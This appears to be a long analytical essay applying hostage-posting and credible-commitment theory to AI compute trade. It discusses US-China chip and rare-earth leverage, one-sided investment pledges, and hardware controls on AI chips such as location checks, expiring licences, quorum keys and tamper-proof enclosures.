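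The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to trade in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A company exposed to hold-up can protect its investment by giving its partner something to lose as well. In the Canadian oil industry, for example, refiners supplied each other with petrol in different regions, so a refiner that cut off its partner in one province risked losing its own supply in another. Williamson distinguished such commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage over a rival.

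### The trust game

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) explains the logic with a simple game. In a version with chips, a buyer decides whether to pay a supplier in advance. If the buyer refuses, both get 0. If it pays and the supplier delivers, each gains 1. If it pays and the supplier keeps both the money and the chips, the supplier gains 3 and the buyer loses 2. Raub calls the supplier's payoff from honouring trust R and its payoff from abusing trust T, so here R is 1 and T is 3. A supplier that cares only about its payoff would cheat. The buyer foresees this and refuses to pay, so both get 0 instead of 1.

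Now suppose the supplier first hands over a hostage that it values at 2.5 and loses only if the buyer pays and the supplier then fails to deliver. Each party can predict the outcome by reasoning backward from the last move.

1. Once the buyer has paid, the supplier gets 1 by delivering and 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 by cheating, so it delivers.
2. The buyer therefore expects 1 from paying and 0 from refusing, so it pays.
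3. The supplier expects 1 if it posts the hostage and 0 if it doesn't, so it posts the hostage without anyone forcing it to.

The hostage works whenever its value to the supplier, K, exceeds T − R, which is 2 here. The pledge of 3 in the notional deal was calculated the same way, since the supplier there gains 7 by breaking the deal in a shock year and 4 by keeping it.

This version puts no upper limit on the size of the hostage. A supplier that intends to deliver would pledge 250 as readily as 2.5, which Raub finds implausible. His extended model therefore adds a cost of setting up the pledge and the possibility of accidents, in which the supplier also loses the hostage through no fault of its own.

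Suppose that accidents happen 20% of the time, that the supplier is paid either way, and that pledging a hostage worth K costs it 0.1 to set up. An honest supplier expects 1 − 0.2K − 0.1, and a cheat gets 3 − K − 0.1. The supplier does better by being honest if K is at least 2.5, but it will post the hostage only if K is below 4.5. If accidents happen 40% of the time, K must be at least 3.33 to prevent cheating, but the supplier won't pledge more than 2.25. With these payoffs, no hostage works once the chance of an accident exceeds about 31%.

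A company that posts a hostage can lose it for obeying the law if its government can order it to stop serving customers within hours. Anthropic would have lost a hostage this way in June 2026 if it had posted one with its foreign customers. The parties can exempt such cases, but then they need someone to judge fault, as they do for a release from escrow.

### Binding, compensating and signalling

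Raub gives the example of an employer that pays to train a new employee who might then leave for a better offer. The employee may buy a house near the office, which makes leaving expensive but gives the employer nothing if the employee leaves anyway. Or the employee may sign a contract to repay part of the training costs if they leave early, which discourages leaving and compensates the employer if it happens. Buying the house is also evidence that the employee plans to stay, because an employee who expected an offer from another city would be less likely to buy it.

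| Effect | What it requires | Example in a compute deal |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The giver values the hostage more than its gain from cheating | A supplier state would forfeit a large deposit |
| Compensating | The injured party receives something of value | The buyer gets part of that deposit |
| Signalling | Posting the hostage costs an unreliable party more than a reliable one | A buyer scraps the equipment of a rival supplier |

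In the last example, a buyer that never meant to return to the rival loses little by scrapping the rival's equipment, while one that hoped to play the two suppliers off against each other can no longer do so. G42's break with Huawei may have persuaded Washington partly for this reason. Cash is a weaker signal because both kinds of government lose the same interest on a deposit. In Raub's model, a hostage separates reliable from unreliable parties only if they lose different amounts by posting it.

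Laboratory experiments suggest that compensation matters more than the theory predicts. In theory, if accidents are rare, a hostage that makes cheating unprofitable should be enough, even if the injured party doesn't receive it. But Raub reports that in much of the experimental work, including Raub and Keren's *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (1993) and later studies by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens, trust and cooperation rose strongly when the hostage also compensated the other player. One explanation is that players doubted their partner would realize that cheating was unprofitable, and wanted compensation in case it cheated.

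Raub also discusses work by Manuela Vieth, who studied whether people treat a hostage as a kindness and reciprocate. If they do, even a token hostage could help, and declining to post one could offend. These experiments involve individuals, and a ministry may be less moved by kindness. Compensation is easier to apply to states, since a foreign buyer with doubts about Washington has the same reason as the players to want payment in hand.

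### When the holder keeps the hostage

A hostage protects the buyer by putting the supplier's property at risk. In the game above only the supplier could cheat, but a buyer that holds 2.5 of the supplier's property can cheat too, by taking delivery and keeping the hostage. Williamson called this the expropriation hazard. The ideal hostage is therefore worth a great deal to the giver and almost nothing to the holder. Williamson illustrated this with a king who loves his two daughters equally and does better to offer the plain one, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her.

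Permission to operate in the buyer's market comes close to being a hostage that is valuable to the giver but worthless to the holder. A buyer state could agree in advance that American cloud companies would lose their licences there if Washington stopped chip deliveries without cause. The companies would lose revenue, while the buyer would gain no asset and have fewer cloud providers. But a hostage with no value to the holder can't compensate it, and the experiments suggest that compensation is what reassures people. The companies would also bear the loss for a decision by the Commerce Department, although they could lobby against it.

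Exchanging hostages only partly solves the problem. Suppose each side pledges an asset worth 3 to itself and 1 to the other. A party that breaks the deal loses 3 but keeps an asset worth 1 to it, so its net penalty is 2. To raise the penalty to 3 with the same ratio of values, each side would have to pledge an asset worth 4.5 to itself. Cash is worth as much to the holder as to the giver, so exchanging equal amounts creates no net penalty, as with exchanged bonds. A third-party holder would avoid this problem.

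The holder must also be willing to enforce the forfeit. After a breach, the holder may gain more by selling the hostage back than by keeping or destroying it, as Charles did with the French princes. A giver that expects to buy its hostage back at half its value will count only half of K when deciding whether to cheat.

### Erratic givers and holders

Raub notes that the mechanism depends on the parties looking ahead at least a little. A hostage from an erratic giver may serve only as compensation, so a buyer should prefer an asset it can sell or use, even though this increases the risk of expropriation.

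An erratic holder does more damage. Suppose that in any year there is a chance h that the holder seizes the pledge for no good reason, and that the giver then has to replace it for the deal to continue. A giver that breaks the deal loses K for certain, but one that behaves well also loses it with probability h, both this year and every year after. In the notional deal, the supplier's condition for keeping its word in a shock year becomes

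7 − K ≤ −hK + 4 × (1 − hK)

which simplifies to K × (1 − 5h) ≥ 3. If the holder never seizes the pledge without cause, a K of 3 is enough, as before. If it does so one year in ten, the supplier needs to pledge 6. If it does so one year in five, no pledge has any effect, because every dollar added to K costs the supplier as much when it behaves as when it cheats. A more patient supplier reaches that point even sooner, since it gives more weight to the future seizures. A buyer that wants a hostage from a supplier therefore has to show that it can look after one.

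### Chips against rare earths

The United States and China each control supplies that the other needs, so each can be said to hold a hostage, though neither offered one. China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, electronics and weapons, and of several other minerals important to chips and military equipment. The United States controls access to the best AI chips and much of the software for designing chips.

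In 2025 the two governments used these controls against each other several times.

| 2025 | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April | Required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | Restricted seven rare earths |
| Late May | Stopped shipments of chip-design software and other goods | Kept the April restrictions |
| June to August | Restored the software and began licensing the H20 | Resumed licences for magnets |
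| September and October | Extended export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, then threatened new tariffs and software controls | Widened its rare-earth controls and applied them abroad |
| November | Suspended the affiliates rule for a year | Suspended the October controls for a year |

The May escalation followed a truce the United States and China reached in Geneva on 12 May. *London Calling*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, attributes the breakdown to different understandings of what each had promised. Washington expected China to lift its April restrictions. Beijing replied that the restrictions covered minerals with possible military uses and were compatible with the agreement. Each side had leverage over the other, but they had not agreed on what counted as a breach.

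The exchange of chips for minerals was most explicit that summer. The United States began issuing H20 licences on 8 August as part of talks on rare earths, according to Oman Observer's *Trump's trade war with China in 2025*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms of the truce that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The American concession on export controls was the suspension of the affiliates rule, and the listed terms don't include chip sales. Trump had said on 29 October that he would discuss a more powerful Nvidia chip with Xi, according to German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025). China agreed to suspend its October controls and to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. According to Morrison Foerster's *United States and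 China Reach Trade Agreement*, the two governments published separate accounts and no joint text, so they could again disagree about what they had promised.

The truce was still in force in early December 2026, but on short extensions, including one of two months that the two governments agreed in September. China's pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls runs to 10 January 2027, as does the American suspension of the affiliates rule under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China has also paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). If either side believed the truce would end on those dates, it would have only about two months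 of benefits to lose. For a party that gains 1 a year from the deal, those two months are worth about 0.17, compared with 4 for a deal with no end date.

Neither side has been fully satisfied. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China's performance on critical minerals "satisfactory, but not excellent". According to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026), American officials told Beijing in early November to carry out its commitments at once. Ten days later Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips, which China's Commerce Ministry said violated the leaders' understandings.

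### Whether the hostages deterred anyone

China's mineral controls influenced American policy in 2025. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that they helped pressure Washington into backing down. They may also have slowed enforcement. In November 2026 Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. If Trump was right, the mineral hostage deterred the United States from enforcing its own rules against cheating as well as from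 breaking the truce.

Deterrence did not stop either government from taking smaller steps against the other. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies to a list of companies that it says help China's military. China then restricted exports to ten American companies and barred 46 from government procurement. In August it banned drone exports to the United States, after Washington blocked new Chinese robots and power inverters and blacklisted 43 companies over forced labour. The timeline in China Briefing's *US-China relations in the Trump 2.0 era* (2025) covers both exchanges. Neither government responded with its strongest controls, which fits Schelling's point about violations too small to trigger a large penalty.

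China's restraint in November is harder to interpret. It extended the mineral pause eight days after the American rule on remote access, when it could have retaliated just by letting the pause lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China "retains a re-escalation switch". Fear of losing access to chips is one explanation, but Xi also wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Trump had just helped to bring back Jensen Huang, who favours chip sales to China. Each of these would have led to the same decision, so the episode is weak evidence that the hostage caused it.

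In Williamson's terms, the controls started as threats. Each government imposed them alone, to gain an advantage, and neither can show the other that it will give them up for good. They also lack the safeguards of a proper exchange of hostages, because no text defines a breach and no third party decides whether one has occurred. However, a continuing supply is a safer hostage than an asset in the other side's territory, because neither side can seize it. China cannot seize chips that Nvidia has not shipped, and if it withholds minerals, its own exporters lose sales.

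### Hostages that lose their value

A continuing supply keeps its value as a hostage only until the other side finds a substitute. According to Stanford FSI, a country's leverage over part of the AI supply chain may be a depreciating asset, because the country may be able to use it only once before others diversify.

China's dependence on Nvidia is falling. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm IDC for the first half of the year. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44%. Four other Chinese suppliers held 19% of the market, bringing their combined share with Huawei to 47%.

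These figures count chips, not computing power, and a Huawei chip does not match Nvidia's best. American licensing also held down Nvidia's sales, so its falling share doesn't show that Chinese customers would have chosen Huawei. Li (2026) makes a similar distinction in the headline *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. China can therefore replace American chips for many everyday uses sooner than for training its best models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. The November rule targets this supply, so the United States may keep some of its leverage for longer, but the rule also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

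The United States has further to go in replacing Chinese minerals. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite. Washington is working on alternatives with allies through Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains. In June, China barred its exporters from selling goods with military uses to MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two possible American sources of rare earths, and barred foreign companies from passing on such goods from China to them. Beijing presented this as retaliation for the Pentagon's list, but it could also slow the companies down if they need Chinese equipment or materials.

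Suppose China and the United States would each lose 5 at first by breaking the deal, and each needs to have at least 3 at stake to keep its word in a shock. China reduces its dependence on American chips by 25% a year, and the United States reduces its dependence on Chinese minerals by 10% a year.

| Years from the start | What China would lose | What the United States would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
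| 1 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 2.81 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 3.28 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 2.95 |

The hostages stop binding China after two years but bind the United States until the fifth. Between those years the balanced exchange is a one-sided pledge, although the agreement itself has not changed. The real rates at which each side's dependence falls are unknown, and if Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, the hostages could stop binding the United States first. Drafters can allow for this by requiring that each side's dependence be measured every year and that the less dependent side add money or another asset when its stake falls below an agreed level. The side that becomes less dependent has to agree to this at the start, while it still needs the deal.

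### Pledges from one side only

Some agreements are one-sided from the start. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea promised $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs on their exports. Under Japan's memorandum with Washington, the American president chooses the projects and Japan has 45 business days to provide the money. If it refuses, the United States may raise tariffs. The partners split a project's profits equally until Japan has received an agreed amount, then 90% goes to the American side.

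Japan and South Korea posted large hostages, but the United States posted nothing, even though it can raise a tariff much more easily than anyone can withdraw a power plant. In Raub's game, by contrast, the party with the opportunity to cheat gives up something first. The weaker side in a negotiation often has to pledge more because it needs the deal more, but its pledge does little to restrain the stronger side. The UAE's investments in American data centres likewise do little to restrain the United States.

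South Korea soon saw that Washington could still change the tariffs. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods from 15% back to 25% because the country's parliament had not yet passed the law needed for the investments. In February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, including the general tariffs that both countries had promised money to reduce. Car tariffs, imposed under another law, survived. By July Washington had announced replacement tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on dozens of economies. A party that pays for tariff relief risks a court abolishing the tariff or the government replacing it.

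In defence of the American position, the arrangement is partly an exchange in instalments, because Japan benefits from low tariffs every year and can stop funding new projects if Washington raises them. South Korea will invest $200 billion in cash and $150 billion in shipbuilding. It negotiated a limit of $20 billion a year on the cash, so after three years it would have at most $60 billion of cash at risk. Under its memorandum, Japan is due to commit all its money by 19 January 2029, the last full day of Trump's term, before a new president decides whether to keep the tariffs low.

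The profit-sharing terms could have provided an American pledge. If a project earned $1 billion a year after Japan had received its agreed amount, the American side would get $900 million and Japan $100 million. The memorandum could have reversed those shares for any year in which tariffs on Japanese goods exceeded the agreed rate. Breaking the promise would then shift $800 million a year from the American side to Japan on that project alone. Congress could still override such a clause, and a president might not care about the loss, but Japan would at least have a claim that an American court could understand.

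Japan and South Korea have other leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists memory chips, wafers, semiconductor materials and production equipment among the American technology industry's purchases from them and from Europe. The report advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation, but describes mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. Japan's national project to build AI models for robots still plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export controls. No published term of the $550 billion deal guarantees delivery of those chips.

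## Controls built into AI chips

A supplier state cannot recall chips that sit in the buyer's building, but it may not need to if those chips stop working without its permission. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or around a chip that reports on its use or limits it. Suppliers want these mechanisms because they could catch or stop diversion without an inspector in every data centre. Buyers worry that a supplier could also use them to stop the chips of an honest buyer.

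### What each control could enforce

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner.

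A deal could use location verification to enforce a promise that chips stay in an approved country. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The centres of Hong Kong and Shenzhen are roughly that far apart, so the method could not reliably show whether one of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong had crossed into mainland China. It also can't show who is using a chip, so it would not detect an excluded customer renting time in an approved data centre.

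Usage metering counts a chip's calculations or records its power draw. It could support a promise about quantity, such as a cap on the computing that goes into any one model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that chips combine their counts so that a developer could prove it had stayed under a limit without revealing the exact figure. Metering is much less useful for determining what the computing is for, because the same calculations can find a software flaw whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

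Limiting the links between chips can hinder training but still allow use, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, while a few can run a finished one. A supplier could lock chips into fixed groups that exchange data at full speed only within the group, so that the buyer could serve its citizens but would struggle to train a rival model. Nvidia tried a milder limit for China after the American export rules of October 2022. It cut the speed at which its H800 chips exchange data to 400 gigabytes per second, from 900 on the H100. Washington banned sales of the H800 to China a year later. The slower links made training harder, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s by organising the work around them.

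Remote commands and expiring licences can both stop an AI chip, but an owner can escape a remote command by disconnecting the machine, because the command has to reach the chip. A chip licence is a signed, expiring digital permission that the chip needs to run at full capacity, so a disconnected chip stops when its licence expires and no new one arrives.

Some products in other industries can already be disabled remotely. In 2022 Russian forces took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and the thieves found it had been locked remotely. In 2025 Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, tested a Chinese electric bus and concluded that the manufacturer, Yutong, could in theory stop it through its software update connection. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had done so. A buyer therefore has to check every channel through which a supplier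 can change a product, including those not designed as off switches.

### What exists at the end of 2026

| Control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location checks | Shipped as software for Nvidia's data-centre chips |
| Proof of a chip's identity and integrity | Shipped, but Nvidia's service supports it only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips |
| Usage metering | Shipped for power, temperature and performance; proof of how much computing a training run used is still a proposal |
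| Limits on linking chips | Shipped in the past as slower links; fixed groups are a proposal |
| Expiring chip licences | Shipped for some software; a proposal for whole AI chips |
| Remote disabling | Shipped in other machines; Nvidia denies having it in its chips |
| A separate processor that enforces rules, in a sealed enclosure | A proposal, with a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside |

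Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, was voluntary when the company first described it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from data about the server and from communication delays. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

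Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what happens to operators that decline. Nvidia's integrity check also does not cover the H200, the chip that Washington licenses for China, because the H200 predates Blackwell. Some honest buyers may welcome the tool anyway. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval for chips. A tracker burdens a smuggler much more than an honest buyer, so a buyer's willingness to accept one is useful evidence of honesty, in addition to the check the tracker provides.

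### A chip licence from issue to renewal

No chipmaker appears to sell an AI chip that needs an expiring licence to run. Nvidia's virtual-GPU software, which lets several users share a chip, does slow down when it cannot get a licence. Under the proposals, a licence cycle would work roughly as follows.

1. The maker stores a unique secret key in each chip, along with the public key of whoever will issue licences. The chip can use the public key to recognise the issuer's signature, but nobody can use it to forge one.
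2. The operator of the data centre sends the issuer the chip's identity number and asks for, say, six months of use.
3. The issuer checks that the chip is where it should be and that the buyer has kept its promises. It then signs a short file that names the chip, the period and any limits on use.
4. The operator loads the file onto the machine. The chip needs no internet connection, so engineers call the method "offline licensing".
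5. The chip's firmware, the low-level code that starts and runs it, checks the signature and the identity number, and rejects any licence that the operator has already used.
6. While the chip works, it counts down the time or the calculations it has left.
7. The operator applies for a renewal before the count runs out. If no new licence arrives, the chip slows to a fraction of its speed or stops.

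A licence that limits the number of calculations avoids the need for a clock that the owner cannot set back, but a busy chip uses it up sooner. The 35,000 chips that the US government authorised for G42 in 2025 would need 70,000 six-month licences a year, which software can issue. Deciding what evidence the issuer should ask for before signing each licence is harder.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think it may be possible to add such a check to existing chips by changing their firmware. The maker or a regulator could then make each renewal depend on evidence that auditors had accepted. Changing the firmware would be much faster than redesigning the chip, but firmware is more vulnerable to physical attack than purpose-built hardware, and it is hard for outsiders to confirm what a proprietary chip's firmware does.

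A control can also fail through its maker's mistake. In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would reach gamers. Within weeks Nvidia released a test version of its driver software that left out the limit. Anyone could copy that file, so one error let any owner remove the limit. A flaw that requires physical work on each chip is less serious, because a smuggler has to repeat it thousands of times.

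### How long a licence should last

Suppose the chips in the notional deal have three years of useful life left. As before, if they earn the buyer 1 a year over that time, they are worth 2.44 to it. The buyer could gain 3 by diverting them, so excluded customers would pay about 1.23 times as much for the same use.

If the chips need a six-month licence, they run for at most six months after the supplier notices the diversion and stops renewing. A customer who expects only those six months of use would pay no more than 0.61. Even if the supplier took a year to notice, the customer would get only 18 months of use, worth 1.72. The licence therefore gives the buyer little reason to cheat, which the agreement could not otherwise prevent.

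The licence also leaves an honest buyer with less if the supplier breaks the deal without cause. Earlier, C stood for the sum the buyer receives in the year of a break, and the deal's future was worth (0.72 + 0.08 × C)/0.28 to a buyer that expects a break one year in ten. C should also include the value of any use the buyer still gets from its chips after the break. That use is worth 2.44 without a licence, assuming the chips run just as well without the supplier's support, and at most 0.5 with a six-month licence.

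| Licence length | Use that the supplier cannot stop just after a renewal | Buyer's gain from diversion | Value of the future to a buyer that expects a break one year in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.08 | 0.10 | 2.60 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2.71 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.86 |
| 2 years | 1.80 | 2.21 | 3.09 |
| No licence | 2.44 | 3.00 | 3.27 |

The second column measures both the supplier's exposure to a cheating buyer and an honest buyer's protection against the supplier. A six-month licence guarantees the buyer six months of use, which the supplier cannot stop even if the buyer cheats. Changing the licence's length shifts risk between them without removing any of it.

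At these numbers, the buyer complies whatever the licence length, because the future of the deal is always worth more to it than diverting chips. Licences matter when the buyer trusts the supplier less. Without them, it would start to divert chips if it expected a break more often than about one year in six. With six-month licences, it would comply even if it expected a break in three years out of four. But a buyer with that little trust in its supplier would not have paid for the data centre, so short licences can prevent diversion without securing the deal.

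In the example, the off switch costs the buyer 0.55 (3.27 less 2.71), or about $550 million. The supplier can compensate the buyer by promising to pay 1.94 if it withholds renewals without cause. That payment plus half a year of use would leave the buyer with 2.44, the same as it would have kept without a licence. The payment is also well under 5, the level at which the buyer would gain by provoking a break. A deposit must back the promise, for the same reasons as any other penalty on a government.

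If a chip licence lasts six months, a supplier that wants concessions can wait until the last week, when the buyer has almost no time left. Renewing the licence every month, for six months at a time, would always leave the buyer at least five months. Alternatively, the parties could divide the chips into six groups whose licences expire in different months. If the supplier then refused to renew, a sixth of the chips would stop working each month. The supplier could therefore answer a small violation with a small cut, and the buyer would have time to react.

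### Licences in advance and shared keys

Every renewal requires the supplier to act, so a buyer can lose the use of its chips because the supplier refuses, makes a mistake or has no one at work. The US government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. If a federal agency had been issuing one-month licences by hand, some would have run out without anyone deciding to break a deal.

The supplier can reverse this default by signing a year or two of licences at the start and giving them to an escrow holder, who passes one on each month unless a panel finds that the buyer has diverted chips. The supplier could then no longer stop the chips just by withholding new licences, because stopping them would take a finding against the buyer. Licences suit escrow better than chips or model weights because they take up almost no space, don't lose value in storage, and are useless to a thief, since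 they work only on the buyer's own chips. The supplier does give up some control, because it cannot easily cancel a licence that the buyer has already loaded onto a disconnected machine.

Quorum control requires a set number of key holders to agree before an action takes effect. Suppose the supplier, the buyer and a neutral body each hold a key, and any two of them can issue a licence. The supplier cannot switch off the chips on its own, because the other two can keep signing licences, and the buyer needs one other signature to keep diverted chips running. If the supplier breaks the deal and the other two keep signing, the buyer gets 2.44 of use instead of 0.5.

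Requiring all three holders to sign would make supply less reliable than having a single issuer. If each holder independently fails to sign a justified renewal 10% of the time, renewal fails 10% of the time with a single issuer, 27% when all three must sign, and only 2.8% when any two signatures are enough.

The last figure assumes that the key holders are independent. The US government's Clipper chip of 1993 encrypted telephone calls but let officials with legal authority listen. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that neither could listen alone. This did not reassure critics, because both agencies belonged to the executive branch and answered to the same president. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption, and the plan collapsed. Key holders in a compute agreement need to be separate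 offices that answer to different governments.

Firmware updates need a quorum too, because anyone who can install firmware alone can remove the licence check, or add one, whatever the rules on licences. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a chip would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it, and different kinds of update could need different parties. They note that an update could also change the rules for approving later updates. Drafters should set the strictest threshold for such updates, because a temporary majority could otherwise use one to make its control permanent.

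### Two keys for a missile

Allies have shared control of nuclear weapons before. From 1959 to 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles. Each needed a British officer's key to start the launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead. The United States later relied less on people and more on coded locks, now called permissive action links, which stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon, including the soldiers guarding it. Members of Congress had worried that allied troops could seize American weapons at European bases, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

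Like a permissive action link on a nuclear weapon, a chip licence keeps equipment on foreign soil unusable until the supplier permits its use. But everyone benefits if either party can prevent a nuclear launch, whereas a hospital or power grid that depends on AI needs its chips to stay on. If each licence renewal needed both the supplier's key and the buyer's, as a Thor missile launch did, the supplier could still shut the chips off by withholding its key. A compute agreement instead needs to keep the chips running unless two parties agree to stop them.

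Countries that could avoid such locks generally did. France built its own weapons. Britain's Trident missiles come from a stock that it shares with the United States, but its submarines can launch them without an American code. Even so, the Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, concluded in 2014 that the force would probably last months rather than years if the United States stopped cooperating completely. Similarly, a buyer that owns chips that run without a license is safe from a sudden shutdown but not from a lasting break in supply.

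### A sealed enclosure that both sides can inspect

The flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposals are meant to provide a control that neither side has to take on trust. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check what the AI chip was doing, sign statements about it and, if the parties wanted, block work that broke agreed rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also disable the AI chip permanently. The tamper detector would work separately from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely.

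The design would be open, so engineers from any country could read it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also suggests that each side take apart a sample of finished devices to check that they match the published plans, and that governments oversee the factories. A buyer would need to inspect both the design and the devices, because reading the design would not reveal a change made during manufacture, and taking devices apart would reveal little about the next firmware update.

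The parties can use the same hardware to verify promises or to enforce rules. If it only verifies, it reports whether a promise is being kept but doesn't block violations. The supplier gains no new power to switch off chips, so it has to respond to a violation by other means, such as withholding the next delivery. If the hardware enforces rules, it can bind a party that ignores penalties, which matters with an erratic partner. But the parties then need to agree on who writes the rules, and the proposal acknowledges that a worldwide system of this kind could invite abuse. The proposal's main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule.

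The proposal includes a simple model of when verification could keep great powers in an agreement to restrain AI development. In the model, states stay in as long as quick detection limits a cheat's chance of winning the race to 75%, they see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from an uncoordinated race, and they think winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance. If the agreement is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, a cheat expects 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1, roughly the same as staying in. A state that thought winning was twice as good would expect 1.35 and leave.

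The ability to run encrypted models on sealed chips is particularly useful for trade in model access. A developer could send its encrypted model to such chips in another country, where the buyer could use it privately without being able to copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The developer could not then withdraw the model. A foreign ministry with these chips could have kept using a model through the June 2026 suspension if the US government had allowed the transfer beforehand.

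Under the same proposal, guarantee processors could require a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, and block the chip if it did not arrive. Whoever signs the updates could then end the "irrevocable" access by not signing. A buyer should therefore ask for a quorum on updates, or for a set of basic uses that no rule or missed update can block. The flexHEG proposal includes a category of irrevocably allowed workloads, and a compute agreement could place hospitals, payments and emergency services in it.

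None of this is close to large-scale use. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data centre construction. They estimated that versions built into the chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, from when a manufacturer began serious work. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034. Engineers could add separate devices to existing servers sooner, but an attacker might find these easier to detach. Until then, a buyer that accepts licences will probably have to trust firmware it cannot fully inspect.

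### Beijing's questions to Nvidia

Chinese officials raised this problem before any licensing system existed. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in advanced chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature.

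Nvidia denied that its chips had any such function. In a 5 August post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a permanent switch built into a chip would be a gift to hackers, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. He distinguished such a switch from software that a customer chooses to install and can turn off. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20 that month.

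The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor at the time, and it may have had other motives, since Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But Nvidia could not settle the question with a denial, because its chips run firmware that Nvidia signs and outsiders cannot fully read, and an honest statement about the current firmware would not cover later updates. The United States had also given China some reason for suspicion. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

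Fleet Intelligence is easier to check in one respect. According to daily.dev's summary of Nvidia's May 2026 announcement, the part that runs on the customer's machines is open source, so a suspicious customer can read its code. The firmware underneath remains closed.

### The Chip Security Act

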